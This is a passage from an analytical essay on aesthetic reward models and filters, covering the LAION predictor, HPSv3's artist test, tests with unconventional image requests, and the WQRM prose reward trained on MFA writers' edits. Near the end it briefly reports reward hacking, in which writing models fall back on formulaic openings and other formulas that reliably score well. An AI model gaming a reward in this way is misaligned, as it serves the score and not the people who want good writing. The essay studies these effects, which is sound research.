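| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
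| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

On WikiArt, the predictor gave especially high scores to two French painters of city streets. It scored 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès above 6.5, with a median of 7.09, and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, with a median of 6.94. Their pictures make up about one in six of the WikiArt images above that threshold. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 pictures reached it (median 5.51), and none of Andy Warhol's 107 (median 5.22) or Salvador Dalí's 479 (median 5.17) did.

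The results depend heavily on the cutoff. At least half of the Picassos, Warhols and Dalís would have passed the cutoff of 5 used for Stable Diffusion, but 15 of the museum's 19 departments had medians below 5, so more than half of the images in each would have failed. The results for a cutoff of 6.5 are more relevant to the many researchers who fine-tune image generators on the small top-scoring subset.

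### Cultural bias or photorealism?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces Western taste, including a fascination with Japan. They also write that it could be more accurate to call it a measure of photorealism, and suggest that the many photographs in its training data may explain this. Both explanations of the low scores could be true.

The museum's departments are a poor test of cultural bias because they differ in medium as well as culture. The predictor scores the photograph, and a vase or a mask is photographed as a catalog record, usually against a plain background. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania (4.72 against 4.71), and Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western canon, has the lowest median in the museum. At the European department's rate, about two of the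 6,191 images from the department of African, ancient American and Oceanic art would reach 6, and 0.2 would reach 6.5, so a count of zero is weak evidence of bias.

The scores for paintings and prints are hard to explain by either a simple preference for Western art or a preference for photorealism. Two Japanese artists, Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, made 55 of the museum's 177 top-scoring images, and their prints use outlines and flat color. On WikiArt, Impressionist paintings, with their loose brushwork, had a slightly higher median score than realist ones (5.89 against 5.87). *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which used the predictor in experiments, also notes that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork.

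However, all 177 top-scoring images were by Western or Japanese artists. The museum has a large collection of Chinese landscape paintings, but none reached 6.5. These paintings share a subject and a flat medium with Hokusai's prints, so their scores are better evidence of a cultural preference than those given to masks and vases. Many of them are in gray ink on long scrolls, though, so color or format might explain part of the difference.

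Instead of comparing different images, Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, took 210 photographs of real faces and made the skin in each lighter or darker in small steps. The predictor scored the unaltered photographs highest on average, and scores fell about equally in both directions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered scores by a similar amount, and blurring the picture lowered them about six times as much. The predictor had seemed to clearly prefer darker skin on AI-generated faces, but that preference disappeared on real faces. An apparent preference for a group can therefore come from the way the pictures were made, which is also the problem with the museum's photographs of objects.

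Xu treats this result as support for the photorealism reading, but the support is limited. Xu uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the original image, not resemblance to a photograph, so a sharp reproduction of a Picasso is as faithful as a sharp photograph of a street. The effects are also small. Xu's index of the penalty was 0.07 points for changes in skin lightness and 0.44 for blur, while the medians for Cortès and Dalí differ by 1.92 points. Xu states that the study does not test how the predictor ranks art from different cultures.

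Among the web images, captions mentioning women appeared more often with images scoring above 6.5 than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people appeared less often. These results are harder to attribute to photorealism, because men are as easy to photograph as women. But Taylor and colleagues did not compare pictures of the same kind, and captions mentioning women may more often belong to portraits, which score well.

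Most of this evidence fits a preference for attractive, recognizable scenes in a conventional style. Cortès's street scenes, Hokusai's landscapes and the Impressionists' paintings are examples, and the preference also fits a contest site where nature and landscape were among the most common subjects. It is not culturally neutral, because people learn what a conventional picture looks like from the pictures around them. A stronger test would compare works that share a subject and medium, such as painted landscapes from China, Iran and the Netherlands.

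### A filter is not a reward

Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Xu compared image generators trained with and without the filter, so their results show which pictures the predictor scores higher, not how the filter affected Stable Diffusion. The first stages of Stable Diffusion's training included pictures that the filter later removed, and the model may have retained some of their variety.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* also used the same predictor as a reward, tuning an image generator to raise the scores of its images. The sharpening described earlier then applies, so the contest votes would narrow the output much more as a reward than as a cutoff at 5.

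It is hard to know how widely either use continues in commercial products. Taylor and colleagues report that developers have used the predictor to select data for at least one internal corporate dataset, and that researchers often use it to evaluate generated images. But companies have become more secretive about training data as lawsuits and criticism have grown. The description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which Stability AI released in 2024, mentions synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data" but does not name the filter.

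## Trained artists as gatekeepers for an image reward model

The LAION predictor took most of its standard from a contest site that anyone could join. HPSv3, the image reward model from Ma and colleagues, relies on professional artists instead, but only through the test its annotators had to pass. HPSv3 has done badly in tests where users ask for unconventional pictures, such as blurred or gloomy ones. Results for other reward models suggest that the artists are at most part of the reason.

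### The artists' test

Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Candidate annotators then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from that set. Between 9 and 19 qualified annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and the team trained the reward model only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. A pair could pass that threshold without a unanimous vote. In one published example, eight votes out of nine gave a confidence of 98%.

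Each step makes the data more reliable. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing the test. Collecting many judgments cancels out individual mistakes, which are likely when people decide quickly (the average times in two published examples were about 6 and 10 seconds). The confidence filter removes pairs with no clear winner.

But the steps also remove people and pictures for reasons other than carelessness. A person who agrees with the artists on 60% of pairs passes about 5% of the time, whether they disagree on the rest because of inattention or different taste. The test may have been hard even for artists. They reached a "convergence rate" of 80%. If this means that a typical artist agreed with the panel's answer on 80% of pairs, that artist would fail about 37% of the time.

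Professionals also agree more about some qualities than others. In *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025), five people with design training compared pictures of chairs, vases and other objects for creativity. The correlation between their rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.71 for shape, 0.63 for material and 0.46 for surface texture. A filter that keeps only the image pairs they agreed on would therefore preserve more of their judgments about shape than about texture.

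The artists influenced HPSv3 less than the test suggests. The annotators who passed included students, teachers and engineers as well as artists, and 89% were between 18 and 40. The dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons, but the final model was trained on a different mix of about 1.52 million, including older collections. Only 652,000 of these, or 43%, came from the part of the dataset that used the artists' test. Another 500,000 were choices by users of Midjourney and of a web application for generating images.

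### An earlier version without artists

HPSv2, the previous model in the series, had no such test. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes the 57 contractors as average annotators with no special training in art appreciation. Candidates ranked 300 groups of images with no fixed pass mark, and those who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. The team hired 61% of candidates. A single annotator ranked each group of four training images, so there was no majority vote or confidence filter.

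However, two other decisions could have taught HPSv2 to penalize unconventional pictures. Wu and colleagues instructed annotators to rank an attractive, clear image above a badly distorted and blurry one, even if the blurry one fit the prompt better, and to rely more on the prompt when two images were about equally attractive. They also had ChatGPT remove words about sharpness, light and image quality from prompts collected from users, so HPSv2 had few chances to learn that someone might want a dim or blurry picture.

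For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues reused the rewritten prompts and 250,000 of the older comparisons. In their own instructions, they told annotators to judge each image by its detail, artistry and other qualities as well as by how well it matched the text.

### Asking for an unconventional picture

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what reward models do when a request conflicts with ordinary taste. They had the language model Qwen3-VL rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs so that each asked for two to four qualities that usually count as faults, such as clashing colors, poor lighting or a chaotic composition. The descriptions of these qualities came from another reward model's instructions for giving bad ratings.

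Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version. The researchers used Qwen3-VL to choose which picture better fit the rewritten caption, and dropped ties. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gave the better-fitting picture the higher score. For comparison, Guo and colleagues included CLIP and BLIP, two programs for matching images with text that have not been tuned on human preferences. Several of the reward models were built from one of these programs, and the LAION predictor also uses CLIP.

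| Model | Who supplied the preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Nobody | 0.965 |
| CLIP | Nobody | 0.913 |
| PickScore | Users of a web application | 0.851 |
| HPS (first version) | Users of the chat service Discord | 0.835 |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | 0.762 |
| MPS | Hired annotators | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | Hired annotators without art training | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | Annotators who passed the artists' test, plus older data and user choices | 0.381 |

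For CLIP, Guo and colleagues also report an F1 score, a second measure of accuracy, which implies that the unconventional picture was the right answer in at least nine out of ten pairs. A program that always chose the unconventional picture would therefore score at least 90%, so BLIP's high accuracy is weak evidence that it matched each request correctly. The table mostly shows how often each model scored the unconventional picture higher when the request called for it. HPSv3 did so in fewer than four out of ten pairs.

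The results for emotions were similar. HPSv3 scored the right picture higher only 19% of the time when the request was for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2 and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. For an example on their conference poster, Guo and colleagues edited a single face to show different emotions and asked for a negative one. HPSv3 gave the happy version 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the fearful one 10.6. Contest photographs on gloomy themes also received lower votes, but those voters were judging quality, while HPSv3 had been given a request for a negative emotion.

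### Real photographs and paintings

The rewritten captions are artificial, so Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs from professional platforms in which blur, extreme exposure or a similar trait seemed deliberate. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that mentioned the unusual style and one that described only the content. An image generator made a clean picture from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the generated picture against the caption that mentioned the style.

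The clean picture lacked the requested style, but HPSv3 scored it 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for photographs that imitated damaged or aging film. This is better evidence than the rewritten captions because photographers had made and published these pictures. However, language models selected and captioned them, so some of the "deliberate" traits may have been accidental.

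About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while ordinary pictures from Google's image generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1. BLIP's average score for how well the captions matched the paintings was 0.996, and it fell to 0.086 when the researchers shuffled the captions, so poor captions do not explain the paintings' low scores.

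This comparison is harder to interpret than the others. HPSv3 was trained on pairs of images that shared a prompt, so it is less clear what a difference in score means when the captions differ. Most of the real images in its new training data were also photographs. Ma and colleagues selected these with a predictor they had trained on 20,000 annotated images, after finding that the LAION predictor strongly favored oil paintings. Limited exposure to paintings could therefore explain part of the low scores. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause matters little in practice, because a generator tuned on such scores would still learn to avoid these styles.

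A model that fits present taste would also miss art that people come to value later. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below the average academic painting. It may be too much to expect a model to avoid this mistake, since nobody at the time could reliably tell a future masterpiece from the many other rejected pictures. *The Scream* is a simpler case because it has been famous for generations.

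### Did the artists cause the low scores?

Guo and colleagues criticize the artists' test and the confidence filter because both discard disagreement, which is where they expect unconventional preferences to appear. HPSv3 has the strictest selection and the worst result, which fits their criticism, but its low scores for Munch and Matisse suggest that the artists were not the cause. Art schools teach both painters as part of the professional canon, so a model that had learned this canon should have scored them well. Trained artists may also tolerate blur and clashing colors more than the public does, in which case the test would have helped.

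HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, scored barely above one half, and Wu and colleagues' annotators had no art training. The two most accurate reward models, PickScore and the first HPS, both learned from people who used image generators for their own purposes. These people wrote the prompts and chose between the resulting images, so someone who had asked for a blurry picture could choose a blurry one. The four models that relied at least partly on hired annotators did worse. This suggests that whether the judge wanted what the prompt describes matters more than whether the judge is an artist.

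Six reward models are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many other ways. HPSv3 uses a much larger vision-language model than HPSv2, which is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. HPSv3 was also trained with a different formula and on newer generated images, with high-quality photographs as an upper standard. A third of its training pairs were users' choices, which should have helped it if the explanation above is right.

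Some of these differences would be fairly easy to separate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate version of HPSv3 on each of three older datasets. Running the 300 requests through those versions would show whether the larger model or the new data caused the drop. Isolating the effect of the artists' test would require two new reward models trained on judgments of the same pairs, one using judgments from people who passed the test and the other using judgments from people who did not.

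The problem did not show up in HPSv3's performance on ordinary comparisons. HPSv3 predicted human choices in PickScore's own test data slightly better than PickScore did (72.8% against 70.5%). Standard tests contain few requests for a deliberately unattractive picture, so a reward model can score highest on them and still fail users who ask for one.

### What happens to the generators

Guo and colleagues also gave both sets of captions to ten image generators. The first two columns of numbers below are average HPSv3 scores, used here only to measure conventional polish. If a generator follows the unconventional request, its score should drop. The last column shows how much a language model's ratings of the relevant qualities changed, so a larger drop means the generator followed the request more closely.

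| Generator | Ordinary caption | Unconventional request | Change in judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | −1.09 |
| DanceFlux (Flux tuned on preferences) | 13.9 | 12.8 | −0.67 |
| PrefFlux (Flux tuned on preferences) | 13.0 | 10.2 | −1.03 |
| Flux Krea (Flux tuned to one team's taste) | 12.1 | 7.7 | −1.30 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.5 | 4.4 | −1.14 |
| Playground (tuned on preferences) | 11.3 | 7.1 | −1.20 |
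| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | −1.31 |
| The same, tuned to follow instructions | 11.5 | 6.6 | −1.26 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | −1.12 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | −3.26 |

DanceFlux was the least steerable. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the unconventional request fit that request no better than its picture for the ordinary caption. It was also poor at showing negative emotions. BLIP rated how well its pictures showed anger at 0.27, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev, but rated them higher than Flux Dev's for happiness (0.61 against 0.50). HPSv3 is unlikely to be the cause, since DanceFlux came from an earlier project whose tuning algorithm Ma and colleagues adopted for their own experiments.

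PickScore's data came from users, with no artists' test, and it usually scored the unconventional picture higher when the request called for it. Yet tuning Stable Diffusion on PickScore nearly halved the drop in polish, from 5.2 points to 2.8, and the judge's ratings also changed less. The formula for the optimum predicts this if PickScore has even a mild preference for attractive pictures. A generator can therefore lose steerability without any professional standard in its reward.

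HPSv3 might still be a better reward than its predecessors for ordinary requests. Ma and colleagues tuned an early version of Stable Diffusion separately on each of four reward models and compared the pictures by eye. The version tuned on HPSv2 often added ornaments and light effects that nobody had asked for, and the version tuned on HPSv3 did this much less often. They did not test requests for unattractive pictures.

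### One team's taste

Flux Krea is the main exception among the generators tuned on preferences. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the Flux developer's announcement of the model, calls it "opinionated" and says its training aimed for realistic, diverse images without oversaturated textures. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of the company Krea's findings, fewer than a million carefully chosen images were enough for the tuning. The team chose to favor one artistic direction because mixing tastes had produced bland compromise images with simple symmetrical compositions and soft textures.

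*the rise of opinionated models* (2025) illustrates the reasoning with one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model trained on either user's choices could learn that user's taste, but a model trained on both would satisfy neither. As with the three prose styles earlier, pooling people's choices can favor work that few of them object to.

Flux Krea followed unconventional requests better than any other version of Flux in the test, even though a model tuned to one team's taste might be expected to handle other tastes badly. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. Krea started from a raw version of Flux with no preference tuning and may have tuned it only lightly, so the model kept more of its original range. Or tuning towards a particular taste, instead of a general one, may have preserved some flexibility.

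The first explanation seems more likely, because it requires only a varied starting distribution and weak optimization. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which had no preference tuning by outside researchers, did about as well by the judge's ratings (−1.31 against −1.30). The team's particular taste may also matter, since Krea's team disliked the glossy look of AI images and many of the test requests asked for pictures without it. A team that liked gloss might have produced a model like DanceFlux. A fair test would tune the same raw model equally hard on one team's choices and on a broad panel's.

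Krea has since changed its emphasis. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, on the company's next model, Lee, Millon and colleagues complain that image generators have converged on a narrow set of default styles and that automatic quality filters can reject deliberate motion blur. They train the model with separate rewards for attractiveness and for following the prompt, and they score prompt-following against a list of requirements taken from the prompt. If a prompt asks for blur, a blurred image could then earn points for following the prompt even if it lost some for attractiveness. The result would depend on how the developers weighted the two rewards.

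### Objections to the tests

Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may favor general preferences by default. A developer could defend an attractive default because most people who ask for a picture of a dog want an attractive one. Guo and colleagues object to what happens when a user explicitly asks for something else, and all the tests above except the scores for paintings involve such a request.

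A more serious problem is that some of the requests describe defects. Few people want a pizza that is blurry, noisy and flat at once, and a reward model that penalizes such a combination may reflect what most users want. The paper argues that only a lack of clarity might count as a technical flaw, that lighting, color, emotion and realism are matters of style, and that photographers also use blur deliberately to show movement or feeling. This is true of the individual qualities but less convincing for random combinations of them. HPSv3 also did badly on the test with real photographs, which avoids this problem.

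The answers to the 300 requests also came from a language model. A check against human ratings found agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second language model, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with the answers in 85.3% of pairs, counting its ties as votes for the conventional picture. PickScore's result was almost the same, at 85.1%, so disagreement between judges may explain why it scored below BLIP. The results for HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are too low to explain this way.

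Nano Banana's results show that a generator can follow unconventional requests without making its ordinary images less attractive. On ordinary captions it scored 12.1, about the same as Flux Dev, and on unconventional requests its score fell to 2.7, by far the largest drop of the ten generators. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-Image also handles both kinds of request well. The test does not show which part of Nano Banana's training made this possible.

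## Professional writers' edits as a reward for prose

In research on prose, professionals have supplied the training data, whereas the professional artists behind HPSv3 only set a test for its annotators. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a set of Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM) on 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had corrected. The models score a paragraph from 1 to 10. Most of the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing.

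### From a correction to a score

The corrections come from LAMP, a collection that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) introduced in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* They used a language model to turn published paragraphs, about three quarters of them from New Yorker fiction, into questions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote new paragraphs to answer these questions. The prompt already told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

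Eight writers edited 200 of these paragraphs and labeled each problem in their own words. The team merged their 50 labels into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. The team kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had used it, which excluded about 5% of the labels. For the first release of LAMP, 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%.

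In one paragraph written by a model, the narrator sits in a parked car in heavy rain and sees a woman struggling with an umbrella, who glances over for help. The model wrote, "I looked away, feeling the weight of my inaction." A professional writer ended the sentence at "away", following the rule "show, don't tell", under which readers should infer a feeling from what a character does. With this and the other edits, the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. Some of the rules come directly from the classroom. One writer objected to phrases like "seemed to amplify", saying that many writing teachers had told him to avoid them.

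Each corrected paragraph becomes four training examples. Two show the draft beside the corrected version, once in each order, with the corrected version as the right answer. The other two each show one of the versions alone, with the score the writer gave it. The team adjusted these scores because some writers scored much more harshly than others (one writer's median score for the drafts was 7, another's was 2). The best-performing WQRM is a fairly small language model trained on 4,000 such examples.

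A reward model can learn more from an edit than from a choice between two unrelated poems, because the two versions differ only where the writer saw a problem. But every pair consists of a machine's draft and an edited copy of it, so none gives WQRM two good paragraphs in different styles to compare. Chakrabarty and colleagues noticed this limit when they wanted to score human writing, so they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in literary magazines, each with a score of 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' professional standing instead of rating each paragraph, so the reward draws directly on a literary canon.

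### How well the score predicts judgments

To test WQRM, the team combined five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 judgments. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the better text. GPT-4o and the newer o3 are general models from OpenAI.

| Dataset | Judgments | What counts as the better text | WQRM | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | An acclaimed author's paragraph, over a model's imitation | 99.8 | 7.5 | 67.7 |
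| Art or Artifice | 144 | Experts' choice among professional and machine-written stories | 80.6 | 56.2 | 85.4 |
| LAMP test set | 1,206 | Writers' choice among drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | An acclaimed author's paragraph, over an MFA student's imitation | 67.3 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | The choice of users on a public website | 51.0 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
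| Average | | | 74.3 | 40.9 | 64.3 |

Two other general models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 51.7% and 46.0%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and o3 was already much better than its predecessors.

WQRM's 74.3% is an average of five percentages, and if every judgment counted equally, its accuracy would be about 70%. Part of its lead comes from recognizing machine-written text, which is enough to judge Synthetic Mirror correctly. Pangram, a program that only detects AI writing, averaged 65.0% on the benchmark.

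WQRM did no better than chance on the one dataset based on public votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are noisy, and they are probably partly right, since no model reached 60% accuracy. But GPT-4o did slightly better than WQRM on this dataset after doing worse on every other one. This may be because WQRM learned a professional taste that the public doesn't fully share.

The team also asked nine writers, recruited through mailing lists from top MFA programs, to rank three versions of the same text. One was a model's first draft, one was a randomly chosen edit by a model trained on LAMP, and one was the edit with the highest WQRM score among 20. The writers preferred the highest-scoring edit, which had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. WQRM's scores matched the writers' preferences on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when the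 two scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time.

### Who the experts are

The 18 writers who edited the first release of LAMP were between 26 and 35 years old and were recruited through MFA mailing lists. Two later studies, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), recruited 28 writers in much the same way. Twenty-seven of the 28 had attended or were attending MFA programs, including those at Iowa, Michigan, New York University and Columbia. All 28 lived in the United States because the university could not easily pay people abroad.

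Chakrabarty and colleagues defend this choice by noting that 17 of the 20 writers on The New Yorker's 2010 list of leading authors under 40 had an MFA. This is good evidence that MFA graduates represent American literary publishing, but not that their taste suits anyone else. All four projects share a lead researcher and a way of finding experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

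The two later studies report the same experiment with different groups of lay readers. The 28 writers imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, using 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 living authors. Readers compared a human excerpt with a machine-written one without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work.

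The table shows how often a majority of judges chose the machine-written excerpt in the version with 131 lay judges.

| | Better writing: experts | Better writing: lay judges | Closer to the author's style: experts | Closer to the author's style: lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 17% | 56% | 28% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned models | 62% | 69% | 81% | 80% |

The version with 516 lay readers counts individual judgments instead of majorities. After fine-tuning, the model had an estimated 58% chance of winning on writing quality with experts and 70% with lay readers. The study's odds ratios for these results, 1.87 and 5.42, look larger because they divide the odds of choosing the machine's text by the odds of choosing the human's, which squares the ordinary odds. For experts, (58/42)² is about 1.9. With prompted models, the odds ratios for writing quality were 0.13 for experts and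 1.82 for lay readers, which correspond to win rates of about 27% and 57%.

So the experts rejected the prompted models' prose while lay readers mildly preferred it, and the two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, concrete images and sentence rhythm. Two experts who read the same imitations of the French author Annie Ernaux both marked one down for explaining too much, the same fault that the writer corrected in the LAMP example.

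Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay judges did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report agreement on writing quality of 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and 0.07 to 0.22 among lay judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. They take this as a reason to rely on experts for such tasks. The philosopher David Hume likewise treated the joint verdict of practiced critics as the standard of taste, but people who had similar teachers might also agree because they were taught the same things.

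### Do writing programs standardize fiction?

Some of the writers in the experiment thought so. In interviews afterwards, one said that MFA students "have the same canon" when they arrive, and another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the "homogenizing impulse" of the programs.

This is an old dispute. According to Australian Book Review, 15 American colleges had an MFA in creative writing in 1975, and 244 had one in 2016. The literary scholar Mark McGurl argued in *The Program Era* (2009) that the rise of these programs was the most important event in American literary history after the Second World War. By his account, the programs' slogan was "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and became "find your voice" in the following two decades. Writers can all follow the first slogan in the same way, but they have to differ from one another to follow the second.

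The critic John Aldridge accused the programs of producing "clonal fabrications of writers". Elif Batuman made a subtler case in her London Review of Books essay *Get a Real Degree*. She accepted McGurl's claim about how much influence the programs have had, as the Poetry Foundation's *Reporting on Planet MFA from Planet PhD* (2010) notes. She also granted that they had raised the technical level of American prose. She writes, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *is content less teachable than style?*, that almost any MFA graduate outdoes Stendhal in lucidity, inventive metaphor and smooth transitions, but that she actually wants to read Stendhal's *The Red and the Black*. Her complaint applies quite well to WQRM, since most of the seven LAMP categories concern technique, and a dull but well-made paragraph gives an editor little to correct.

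Batuman also objected that program fiction rarely refers to other books, and that McGurl sometimes seemed to ignore literature from before Henry James. In *A Response to Elif Batuman*, McGurl found the second objection odd because his book is mainly about fiction after 1945. He is also more sympathetic to the programs than Batuman is. Louis Menand's review *Show or Tell* (2009) calls the workshop a mix of "ritual scarring" and group therapy. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, Menand compared McGurl's picture of the field to an ant farm in which the ants are extremely interesting.

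In 2016, Richard Jean So and Andrew Piper tried to settle the matter by using a computer to compare 100 novels by MFA graduates with 100 by authors without the degree, looking at features such as diction, theme and setting. One of the differences gave a discussion of their article its title, *MFA novels prefer names like Ruth, Pete, Bobby, Charlotte, and Pearl*. Electric Literature's *MFA vs. CPU* objected that the comparison included no fiction from before the programs existed, and that the wider debate ignores the editors and reviewers who decide what gets published. An author without an MFA may also have taken workshops in college or learned from the same books. Similar novels in the two groups could therefore mean either that the programs had little effect or that they influenced writers in both groups.

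There is better evidence that the programs influenced fiction than that they made it uniform. But a reward model learns only from its experts' corrections, not from their novels, and writers whose books are very different may still cross out the same sentences.

### Shared faults, different repairs

In the 2024 study, three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. They often marked the same phrases but fixed them differently. In one paragraph, the numbers on a scale were "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer changed this to "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers race to "some unseemly height", and the third cut the phrase. A reward model trained on many such edits gets a consistent signal about what to avoid but a much weaker one about what to write instead.

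Penalizing the faults that models share could make their writing more varied. Chakrabarty and colleagues found the word "unspoken" in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs, and all three models overused phrases such as "hung in the air". Writers made similar kinds of edits to each model's work and saw no significant difference in quality between the models. The models seem to have picked up these clichés in training, perhaps from overlapping data or from other models' output, so a reward that made the clichés rare would move models away from an unintended default.

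If cutting is the easiest way to raise the score, a model could learn to replace clichés with the same spare style everywhere. Even picking the best of 20 versions could have this effect. In an extreme case, where one version in ten is spare and the score always favors spare prose, the winner would be spare 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Nobody has shown that WQRM has such a preference. Researchers could test for one by scoring passages from the 50 authors in the imitation experiment and checking whether those with long or ornate sentences score lower.

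Fine-tuning on individual authors is a more promising way to get variety. It trains by imitation, so it avoids the sharpening described earlier, and 30 authors give 30 models with different targets. Expert and lay readers together preferred the fine-tuned model to the human imitators for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on writing quality. The median cost was $81 per author. But the experiment measured how close each model came to its author, not how much the 30 models differed from one another. Somebody also has to choose the authors, and many lawsuits concern the use of their books without permission.

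No published study appears to have trained a model to raise its WQRM score and then measured the variety of its writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the score only to choose among finished edits. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) comes closest, but it trained models for both quality and diversity by another method and then used WQRM to check quality. After training, three of the models wrote more varied stories, and each also received the highest WQRM score in its model family. High scores and variety are therefore compatible, but the result doesn't show what happens when models are trained to raise the score.

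Experiments with other writing rewards have had mixed results. The model in *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) sometimes fell back on formulaic openings such as "Early morning..." because they reliably scored well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that added penalties during training as the model found new formulas. An early penalty targeted dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself, and a later one targeted stories that invent a whole society as a metaphor for a single emotional lesson. By contrast, *RISE-RL* (2026), which uses written criteria to guide training, reports better quality and a 5.8% gain in diversity over the starting model. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to encourage variety directly, while requiring complete stories that fit the prompt.

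### Language models as judges of stories

Professional judgments are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge instead. This could build a different narrow standard into the reward. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the acclaimed author's paragraph more than 90% of the time. If post-training makes models write more predictably, it might also make them rate predictable writing more highly.

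In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this with two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used versions from before and after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and had each version write very short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. To measure how predictable a story was, they had another model read it and recorded the probability that model assigned to each next token.

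Training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point, although the data are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. The untrained OLMo-2 model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories, so any such preference in that family would predate post-training.

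When asked which story was more creative, the judges also increasingly favored longer ones, and they no longer reliably chose a story over a copy of it with the words in random order. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Every judge passed this test when asked which text was better, so a developer who wants creative stories may get a worse reward by asking which is more creative.

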